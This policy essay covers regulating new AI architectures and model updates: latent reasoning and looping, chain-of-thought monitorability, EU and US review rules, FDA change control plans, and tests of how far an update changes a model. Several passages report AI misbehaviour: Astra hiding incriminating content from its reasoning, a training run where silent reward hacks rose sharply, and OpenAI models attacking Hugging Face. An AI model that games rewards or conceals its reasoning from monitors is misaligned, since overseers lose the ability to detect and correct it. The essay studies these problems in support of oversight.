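Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. A transformer normally uses its final hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, to choose one token. A design called COCONUT instead feeds that hidden state back in as the next input and produces words only for the answer. According to *Ulterior Motives* (2026), these "continuous thoughts" have no inherent meaning as text, which makes them both efficient and hard to monitor.

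Latent reasoning could be considerably more efficient than reasoning in tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, though models surely use far less of it. But existing methods typically use only about ten latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026).

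Looping, also called recurrent depth, is a milder change. The model runs its hidden state through the same layers more than once, so 40 layers used twice compute as deeply as 80 but need the weights of only 40. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, adds that only part of the architecture uses it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it. If the reports are right, one of the most capable models on the market already uses looping.

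Other companies are working on similar ideas. ByteDance Seed's *Recycler* (2026) describes a model that still writes ordinary tokens but also passes each hidden state on to the next step. The model outperformed others with two to three times as many weights.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion model starts with a block of blanks. It guesses all the missing tokens at once, keeps the guesses it is most confident about, and repeats until it has filled every blank. Some versions start with random tokens instead and replace them. Each pass can settle several tokens, so these models can write thousands of tokens per second, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026). Many can also correct earlier mistakes, whereas an ordinary model can't change a token once it has produced it.

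Diffusion models have grown quickly. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled one to 100 billion parameters. Google has released one with 26 billion parameters, NVIDIA has released a family with up to 35 billion, and the company Inception sells one called Mercury 2.

Google built Gemma Diffusion by continuing to train an ordinary Gemma model. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, it therefore seems to count as a later stage of that model, although it generates text very differently.

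### Models that keep learning

The weights of most language models stay fixed after release until the developer publishes an update. Titans, a design Google researchers published at the end of 2024, has a memory component whose weights change while the model reads, so two copies can differ after reading different documents. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and Hope, a related Google design from November 2025, had 1.3 billion, both far fewer than commercial chatbots have.

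Learning after release doesn't require a new architecture, and an ordinary product has taken it much further. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor described how it retrains its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releases new versions several times a day. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day. If a reviewer spent a week testing one version, it would be replaced before the review ended.

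### Which evidence carries over

Task benchmarks work best on new architectures because they score answers regardless of how the model produced them. Testers still have to choose the right settings. For example, a diffusion model usually does better when it makes more passes over the text, so a test at the fastest setting can understate how well the model performs for users willing to wait.

Compute thresholds are less reliable. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that they are based on the assumption that scaled-up pretraining is the main source of new abilities, and become less useful when abilities come from elsewhere. A new architecture can also raise or lower the ability a developer gets from each operation. Some studies have found that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much compute as an ordinary model to predict text equally well, though later work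 has improved its efficiency. At that ratio, a diffusion model at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would predict text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 6×10^23 FLOP. If *Recycler*'s results hold at larger scales, a developer using that design could reach a given ability with less compute than expected when the threshold was set.

Looping also makes a common method of estimating training compute inaccurate. The method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. If the model runs all its layers twice, the true figure is about 1.2×10^25, which is above it. The developer knows the true figure, but an outsider who knows only the model's size and data would underestimate it.

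Interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal computation, carry over in part. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) applies two standard methods to continuous thoughts, which are reasoning steps a model keeps as hidden states instead of text. It compares them with written reasoning steps, then alters them to see whether the model's output changes as predicted. Researchers can reuse these methods but have to validate them again on each design, because a pattern in the hidden states may have no effect on the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this point in its title. If a model keeps learning, researchers have to repeat the validation as its weights change.

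Safety margins from past models are perhaps the easiest evidence to misuse. In defending Astra, Pachocki said that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can also solve more without written reasoning. A model could therefore have the same depth as GPT-4 and still do much more reasoning without writing it down.

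### Checking the links one by one

In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds offers a more exact way to decide what carries over. He argues that a result about one system supports a claim about another only if five things match: the object (the exact system), the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If one of them differs, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter, and a shared product name isn't evidence. Reynolds adds that even when all five match, the claim can fail if it relies on an assumption that no longer holds.

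The table applies this to two inferences. In the first, OpenAI concludes from a user trial that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a familiar design, is fit for release. In the second, a reviewer concludes that reading written reasoning will expose misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra because it did so in GPT-5.6 Sol. (The second inference is hypothetical.)

| Link | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
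| Object | Matches: users tried the update itself | Differs: a new model, reportedly with looped layers |
| Population | Partly matches: a small group stood in for 500 million weekly users | Partly matches: Astra can take on harder tasks |
| Conditions | Match: ordinary use of ChatGPT | Match if the same monitor reads the reasoning |
| Outcome | Differs: the trial measured approval, not sycophancy | Matches: the share of misbehavior caught |
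| Period | Differs: a short trial, then continuing use | Differs: the evidence predates Astra |

The inference about the familiar model fails mainly at the outcome, and a reviewer who looked only for changes in architecture would have missed this. The inference about Astra fails at the object, and it also assumes that a model has to write down what the monitor is meant to detect. A model that can do more reasoning internally may not have to.

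OpenAI tested Astra afresh and found that its monitorability, the ease with which an observer can detect misbehavior, had fallen. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. AISI and Irregular ran the hacking tests on Astra itself, so those results did not have to be inferred from Sol's.

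### The dispute over readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called written reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper, co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended that developers consider how their development decisions affect this opportunity. Architecture is one of those decisions. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, when the news about Astra broke, that Pachocki was a co-author of the 2025 paper.

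Some of the sharpest critics of Astra had also signed that paper. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the report, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and did not sign the paper, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. But several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If looping becomes normal, competitors may extend it until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

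Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author and then an OpenAI researcher, likewise attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo. Machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka noted that no one had publicly confirmed that looping caused it, Sify reports.

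OpenAI's November study partly supports both sides. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did better pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could also make models better at controlling what they wrote. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that better pretraining improves reasoning without a chain of thought. A model's reasoning can therefore become less readable even if the company never changes its architecture.

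A model's reasoning can become unreadable especially fast if the model is trained on the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document about a small experimental run that did this. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick rather than by doing the task. Silent hacks, which the model didn't mention in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of the total. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

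Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the hacks that a model mentions and 30% of those it doesn't mention. It would miss about 12% of all hacks at the start of Google's run and 29% at the end. Anyone who assumed at the end that it still missed only 12% would underestimate the misses by more than half.

Critics of chain-of-thought monitoring doubt that written reasoning ever faithfully reflected what the model computes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can use hidden states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model finishes writing its reasoning. In some cases, they could stop the writing early with little or no loss of performance. If the written steps only partly reflect the computation, a rule that favors models with written reasoning favors models that look easier to inspect than they are.

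A clean chain of thought doesn't prove good behavior, but a monitor can be useful without a complete record of the model's reasoning. After several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Written reasoning is probably most informative on long, difficult tasks, which a model can't do without writing some of its reasoning down.

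A review that values readability tends to favor familiar designs. This preference is justified on safety grounds if the reviewer cares about the evidence and would mark down an ordinary transformer just as much for losing that evidence, but it becomes a bias if the reviewer checks only whether the architecture is new, as the Google run shows.

Reviewers can increasingly measure readability directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets OpenAI uses for this. Developers may also be able to restore some of the readability they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

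Winter and OpenAI differ on how much readability is enough. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers must not make models less scrutable in order to make them more capable. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in readability, added monitoring, and said it wouldn't accept further degradation "beyond a limit". It didn't define that limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model exceeds it.

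Diffusion models can write out their reasoning like any other model, and a monitor could in principle read the draft from every pass. But modern versions also carry hidden states from one pass to the next, which greatly improves quality, and the drafts don't show that information. Developers can also steer a diffusion model at each pass with a second program that scores the draft for a desired property. They mostly use this in areas such as molecule design, but it might also help keep harmful content out of text. A reviewer who looked only at the oversight a new architecture takes away would miss this option.

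### Novelty and danger

A new architecture can be weak. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained what was then the largest publicly known diffusion model of its type. It had 10 billion parameters and took 10^22 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. The models that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, reasoned in readable text, as OpenAI's models had for years.

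It's also hard to say what counts as a new architecture. Researchers were publishing work on looped transformers years before Astra, and Gemma Diffusion generates text in an unusual way, but its developers started from familiar weights. The EU's Code of Practice avoids part of this problem because its criterion is whether an architectural difference could foreseeably increase risk, not whether there is one.

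Existing tests may be less reliable on a new architecture, but how much this matters depends on the model's score. Suppose a new design completes 2% of a set of hacking tasks and a familiar one completes 40%. If the tests might understate the new design's ability by a factor of five, its true rate could be as high as 10%, still only a quarter of the familiar model's. If the new design had scored 15%, its true rate could be as high as 75%, and the reviewer would have good reason to keep testing.

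## Who gains when updates are reviewed lightly

A review that reuses evidence about older models is cheaper for a company that already has some. This is one of four advantages that an established developer may have over a newcomer:

- It can compare a new model with its own accepted ones.
- It can spread the fixed costs of review over more releases.
- It knows the reviewers and the rules.
- It can keep selling old products while a new one waits.

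Only one advantage, the comparison with older models, comes directly from lighter review of similar products. The others would exist even if every release got the same review, though light review of updates can increase them.

### Finding a reference model

A developer needs "sufficient visibility" into its reference model to get lighter treatment under the EU's Code of Practice. It automatically has this for its own models, but for another developer's model it needs the weights and the other information required for a full assessment.

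It is sensible to require access to both the old and new models, because nobody can show that they are alike by examining only one. But a newcomer has no older model, and an established company is unlikely to share its best model's weights with a rival. The newcomer could use an open model for the comparison, but the weights may not be enough, since publishers of open models often keep their training data and internal test results private.

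To serve as a reference model, an open model released since July 2025 must also have been through a full assessment, and a newcomer may be unable to find out whether it has. Older open models don't need a full assessment, but a competitive new model would probably score higher than they do on the relevant benchmarks, which normally disqualifies the new model from lighter review. An established developer gets a new reference model each time it completes a full assessment with acceptable results.

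### Three companies

Suppose three companies want to sell equally safe models in Europe. An established developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model that it has fully assessed. A newcomer trains a model from scratch with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, so the systemic-risk duties apply. An adapter, a company that builds on other developers' models, fine-tunes an open model using 10% of the compute originally used to train that model.

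The established developer uses its flagship as the reference model and skips outside evaluation. The newcomer has no suitable reference model, so it must meet all the duties. The adapter has stayed below the one-third threshold, so none of the duties apply to it.

Suppose a review team costs $4 million a year, a full review of one model costs another $1 million, and a light review costs $200,000. (These figures are invented.) The table shows what each company would pay in a year.

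| | Established developer | Newcomer | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 1 new model, 7 updates | 1 new model | 4 fine-tunes |
| Total cost, light review of updates and no review of fine-tunes | $6.4 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Cost per release | $0.8 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Total cost, full review of everything | $12 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Cost per release | $1.5 million | $5 million | $2 million |

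The lighter rules save the established developer $5.6 million and the adapter $8 million, but they save the newcomer nothing in its first year. Abolishing them would still hardly help the newcomer. Its bill would stay the same, and the established developer would still pay far less per release. Most of that difference comes from the $4 million review team, which the newcomer has to pay for with a single product. In its second year, the newcomer can use its first model as a reference and start releasing updates too.

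### Review costs and training costs

Developers rarely disclose what a safety assessment costs them. The European Commission published estimates for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For an average system costing €170,000, it expected companies to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's cost in total.

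A supporting study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. A company with one average product would pay more for the quality system than for the product. For a company with twenty products, the system would cost about €10,000 to €17,000 per product.

These were forecasts for products much smaller than a frontier model. The cost of training a frontier model can be estimated from compute. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4×10^14 FLOP per second in practice, 10^25 FLOP take roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a training run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold costs about $14 million, and one at the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which used about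 a third of the EU threshold. None of these figures includes salaries, experiments or failed runs.

Review would add 10% to the cost of the final run if it cost $1.4 million at the EU threshold or $14 million at the American one. A dozen specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, so review could be a real burden for a company just above the EU threshold. At the American threshold, computing would cost far more than review, and the state laws also require less work.

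### Who saw the White House framework

Even a newcomer that hires specialists can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. The White House hasn't published its voluntary framework for testing models before release, and companies that weren't invited to discuss it "remain in the dark about its contents", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The White House went over the framework with companies on August 4, 2026. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and quotes a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports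 that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Probably a few small companies attended and most weren't invited.

The largest companies also have access to more senior officials. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls after a roundtable with President Trump, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

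Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage, because if only the largest companies know the rules, they could gain undue influence over the regulator and entrench the use of their own models. The signatories accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they want it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

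The letter doesn't name a lab that has lost business or delayed a model because of the secrecy. The framework doesn't require an uninvited company to do anything, and the June executive order lets any developer ask the government whether its model is covered. But a company that already knows the criteria can plan its tests and launch date around them, while a newcomer has to ask first.

Open models are outside the framework, which could help or hurt their developers. Nolan reports that some people expect companies trying to catch up with the leaders to face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models because they seem "government-approved", even though the government hasn't said that passing its tests amounts to approval.

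### The government's reasons for secrecy

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the program, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

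The framework is seven pages long. The government says releasing it or the other records it withheld on security grounds could cause "grave damage to national security". To withhold the framework, it also relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on legal privileges that cover matters such as internal deliberations. Another 28 records name the "trusted partners" that may use a model before its public release. The government says these names came from confidential customer lists. The last record is a draft executive order.

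The commercial reason is convincing for the 28 records, because a rival could use them to identify a developer's most important customers. But the government doesn't apply that reason to the framework. National security could justify hiding the attacks used in the tests, but it's harder to see how it would justify hiding deadlines or the rules for taking part.

A columnist at Semafor suggested instead that there isn't much to hide yet, which would be consistent with the document being only seven pages long. If so, the companies that attended the August meeting learned less than their rivals fear, and contact with the officials running the reviews may be worth more than the document.

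### Income during the wait

Suppose an established developer earns $90 million a month from an old model, and a new one would raise this to $100 million. A three-month review costs it $30 million in lost sales, but it still takes in $270 million from the old model. A newcomer whose first model would earn $10 million a month loses the same $30 million, but it has no other income and still has to pay its staff during the review.

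Light review of updates strengthens an established company's position, because it can keep improving its old model while the new one waits for review. But the waits are short for now, since the EU's Code doesn't require developers to wait for approval and the White House framework allows the government up to 30 days. An old product also isn't always a safe source of income, as Anthropic found when export controls took Mythos and Fable off the market.

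### Whether light review entrenches large companies

The argument that lighter review of updates entrenches established developers is strongest for a newcomer that trains a large model from scratch. Companies below the compute thresholds avoid the heaviest duties, and size thresholds, such as California's revenue test, reduce the burden for some companies above the compute thresholds.

Small companies that adapt other developers' models may gain even more from light review than the established developers do, as in the example above. But the EU's one-third rule keeps their costs low only while they rely on another developer's base model. A company that trains a large model of its own takes on the full duties. The rule thus makes it cheaper to build on an established developer's model than to replace it.

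Some newcomers to frontier AI are experienced and well funded. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Nolan reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is investing in it and will provide computing resources for at least the first year. Founders like these know the industry, but they can't count Google's models as their own when they need a reference model.

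The EU's enforcement and California's law both began only in 2026, too recently for any effect on market shares to be clear. Computing costs would keep most companies out of frontier development even without reviews, so a market with few developers wouldn't by itself show that the rules had entrenched them.

### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law apply to large developers, whatever models they make. Its sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommends selecting developers, rather than models, for review.

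Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regular reporting partly because nobody has a good definition of a new model. If every small adjustment counted as one, developers would have to write too many reports. A looser definition could miss dangerous changes, because no one is sure which technical features create the risk. Under their proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious added risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new form of algorithmic design.

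Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can review each drug separately. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American financial regulators supervise the bank itself. The silent updates and changed system prompts described earlier support the comparison with banks.

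Most newcomers would be exempt. If review cost $5 million a year, as in the invented example, it would take at most 0.5% of a covered company's research budget. The proposal would still cover some start-ups that a revenue threshold misses, such as a company that spent $1.2 billion on research before its first sale. California's heavier duties wouldn't apply to that company.

The proposal would also remove much of the extra paperwork for new architectures, since a covered company would have to file regular reports no matter what it builds. Assessing a new architecture would still take more work than assessing an update, because the developer would have fewer earlier results to rely on.

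A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. They also argue that evasion would be obvious because there are so few American frontier developers, five to ten by their estimate.

A more serious problem is that a small company could build something dangerous. If a new architecture let a start-up match the leading models' hacking ability for $100 million, Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would not cover the start-up. A compute threshold could also miss that model if it took little compute to train, but it would miss an efficient model from a large developer too, which their rule would cover. They acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good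 answer for how to regulate those companies.

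## Ways to match the depth of review to the change

Even if regulators supervised developers instead of models, someone would still have to decide how closely to examine each change. One approach is to decide in advance. A medical device company can file a change control plan with the FDA, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests they must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

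### FDA change control plans

The FDA introduced the idea of a predetermined change control plan for AI software in 2019. Congress wrote it into law for all types of device in December 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance on AI-enabled devices two years later, according to a staff webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out in August 2025 and covers the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes. Plans are optional, and the three parts they should contain are the same as in the previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the source of the details below.

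The first part describes the planned changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Typical examples are retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, or accepting images from another make of scanner. The company also says how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the change, and whether all copies will change in the same way or two hospitals could end up with different versions.

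The second part is the test protocol. For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It has to keep the test data separate from the training data and should generally collect the two sets at different sites. It sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version.

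In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and then of all the changes together. It also has to cover effects on parts of the device that it doesn't plan to change.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company sells an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unflagged) stay above set limits. The retrained system is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the company can release it. The company then wants to change the dose of the imaging drug that comes with the system. The plan doesn't mention the dose, and the change could affect safety, so the company needs a new submission.

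Comparing each update with the original device limits drift. Suppose a system detects 94% of cancers, and each version may be one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates, it could detect as few as 84%. If no version may be more than one point worse than the original, the tenth update must still detect at least 93%.

### What a plan can't cover

A plan can't change a device's intended use, and the FDA generally wants the specific diseases and patient groups to stay the same too. The plan can include a new architecture, such as a neural network with more layers, if the company justifies each such change. But the company has to foresee the change when it writes the plan, which is easier for an extra layer than for a design nobody has tried.

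If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

Congress added two safeguards in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell a flawed device on the promise of a later fix. And only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. A competitor therefore can't base a 510(k) on an updated version that no reviewer has seen. An updated version can also serve as a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

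### Uptake and criticism

Few companies seem to use these plans. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a count of about 35 devices with plans by mid-2024 and roughly 18 more later. Thirty-five would be less than 4% of the 950 AI devices that Lee and colleagues examined in their study of recalls.

A company has to put work into a plan before it knows whether it will need one. The FDA expects to negotiate the text with the company, and if they can't resolve a problem, the agency might not authorize the device until the company withdraws the plan. A plan probably suits a company that retrains its model every few months much better than one that updates its software every two years.

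FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* criticizes a separate draft that would extend the guidance to all device types. The draft rules out plans for any change that introduces a new risk, although the law contains no such ban. The FDA has reason to be cautious, since it is hard to write a test for a risk nobody has studied. But the ban would make plans useful mainly for familiar technology, which is the bias people worry about in the 510(k) pathway.

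Outsiders also have trouble checking the plans. The FDA recommends that companies publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. But *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits that found device submissions persistently lacked the technical detail needed to judge a model's reliability.

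Repeated testing is another weakness. The 2024 edition lets a company test again if it finds that a failure had nothing to do with the plan, for example because a data file was corrupted. That's reasonable, but every extra test gives a bad version another chance to pass. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad versions, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). The FDA asks for a statistical plan in advance, which could correct for this, but it doesn't intend to re-examine each change made under an accepted plan.

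### Declaring where an update may act

A medical device usually has one job, and its maker can test whether it still does that job well. A language model answers questions about everything, so an update meant to improve its medical answers might also change its legal ones. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, published a method for checking this:

1. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is supposed to affect, such as medical questions. It publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code computed from the text, so that nobody can rewrite the declaration later without being caught.
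2. The developer trains the update.
3. The developer runs the old and new models on the same questions, taken from ordinary use, and counts how often their answers differ outside the declared area. Usama and Qadir call this rate leakage.
4. The update passes if a statistical test shows that leakage is below a set limit.

Nobody needs to know the correct answers, because the test only compares the two models. This makes the test easy to run, but it also means that an improvement outside the declared area counts as leakage.

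A test of how much the model changed overall wouldn't work, because a useful update is meant to change some answers. If m is the share of questions inside the declared area, then:

total change = m × change inside + (1 − m) × change outside

For one medical update, m was 18.4%, and the update changed 22.1% of the answers inside the area and 9.9% of those outside, or about 12% of all answers. Even with no leakage, the total would have been about 4%, so a strict limit on total change would reject an update that did exactly what its developer declared.

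### The error guarantee

Suppose the limit is 2%. If an update changed 2% of the answers outside its area, the chance of seeing no change in 149 questions would be just under 5% (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049). A tester who passes an update only when all 149 answers are unchanged therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing one that exceeds the limit.

This works only if the tester decides on the number of questions beforehand. Testers are often tempted to keep checking the results and stop when they look good. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, someone who repeated an ordinary test after every five questions wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit. Their own tests keep the risk of a wrong pass below 5% no matter when the tester stops. For an update with no leakage, the version that works for a single limit chosen in advance needs 172 questions, while the version that works for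 every limit at once needs 451.

A developer that tests four candidate updates and releases the best one has to divide the 5% among them. Device companies could use the same correction when they test several versions under a change control plan.

### What the tests found

Usama and Qadir tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas. Most updates were narrow fine-tunes on a few thousand examples or fewer.

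The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B mentioned above changed 9.9% of the model's answers to nonmedical questions. Usama and Qadir describe it as the kind of update that silently rewrites a tenth of a model's legal answers, but their figure covers all nonmedical questions, not only legal ones. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed these changes, because accuracy on nonmedical questions rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

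Another update was meant to teach the model a company rule to file science and technology news under business. It succeeded, but it also changed 21.8% of Qwen's answers on other subjects. In the training examples, "science and technology" was always option D and "business" was always option C, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options reduced that share to 7.9%.

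The most extreme update used only 400 examples, each teaching the model a false fact, yet it changed 98.1% of Qwen's answers outside the declared area. The model had learned to avoid the answers it would otherwise have chosen as true, and its accuracy on other questions fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

None of the ordinary medical, legal or news updates to the two main models passed, even with a limit of 5%. Usama and Qadir then added a penalty during training that discourages the new model from departing from the old one:

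training loss = loss on the new task + β × KL(old model, new model)

KL measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ on a sample of ordinary questions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows leakage without the penalty and with it at β = 1.

| Update | Qwen, no penalty | Qwen, penalty | Llama, no penalty | Llama, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
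| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

With a suitable β, all six updates met the 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 questions. They met it again when Usama and Qadir retrained them and tested them on questions set aside until the end. On Qwen, the penalty reduced the gain in medical accuracy from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The penalty also worked on the 72-billion-parameter model, but updates to the Mistral model still failed most tests.

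### Limits of the method

The method works for outputs that amount to a decision, such as a letter or a category, but not for conversation. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged Qwen model and altered only how many requests the computer handled together, the substance of 21.4% of its chat replies changed. This happens because tiny numerical differences grow over a long reply, and it means that no update can pass a 5% limit when the old model already differs from itself by 21%.

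The method would therefore struggle to catch emergent misalignment directly, since Betley and colleagues observed it in answers to open-ended questions. A tester could have a second model label each answer harmful or harmless, and then compare the labels. Usama and Qadir suggest summarizing long responses as decisions in this way but haven't shown that it works.

An average can also hide a serious local change. One version of the false-facts update, trained with the penalty, had leakage of only 5.3% on Qwen but rewrote about 90% of the answers to a group of closely related questions. Anyone concerned about a particular set of questions, such as those about suicide, would have to declare and test it separately. And a developer could pass easily by declaring a very large area, so the certificate has to state how much of the model's use the area covers.

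Each of these updates had a single purpose. But a version update from a large developer combines many kinds of training and is meant to improve the model nearly everywhere, so there is hardly any behavior outside its purpose to test.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the current weights in which every possible model meets a stated standard, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Any update that stays inside the region meets the standard, whatever data the developer used, so retesting for that standard would be unnecessary. But they can't calculate the largest such region exactly, so they use a smaller one that may exclude good updates. They tested the method on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying hate speech, which are much simpler than running a general chatbot.

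### Comparing with a fixed model as well as the last version

The FDA's double comparison could also work for AI models in general, though this is an inference from the device rules. A developer would compare each update with both the previous version and the last model that had a full review.

Usama and Qadir's results show why the second comparison helps. They applied four updates to Qwen in a row, each with the penalty. Adding up the certified limits for the separate steps showed only that the final model differed from the original on at most 12.0% of questions outside the declared areas. Testing the final model directly against the original lowered that limit to 5.2%, and the measured difference was 4.3%. Summed limits also become useless after enough updates, since at 5% per update they reach 100% after 20 updates.

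The developer has to keep the old model available and rerun it whenever the tests change. This takes much less compute than training, though it may require old software and hardware.

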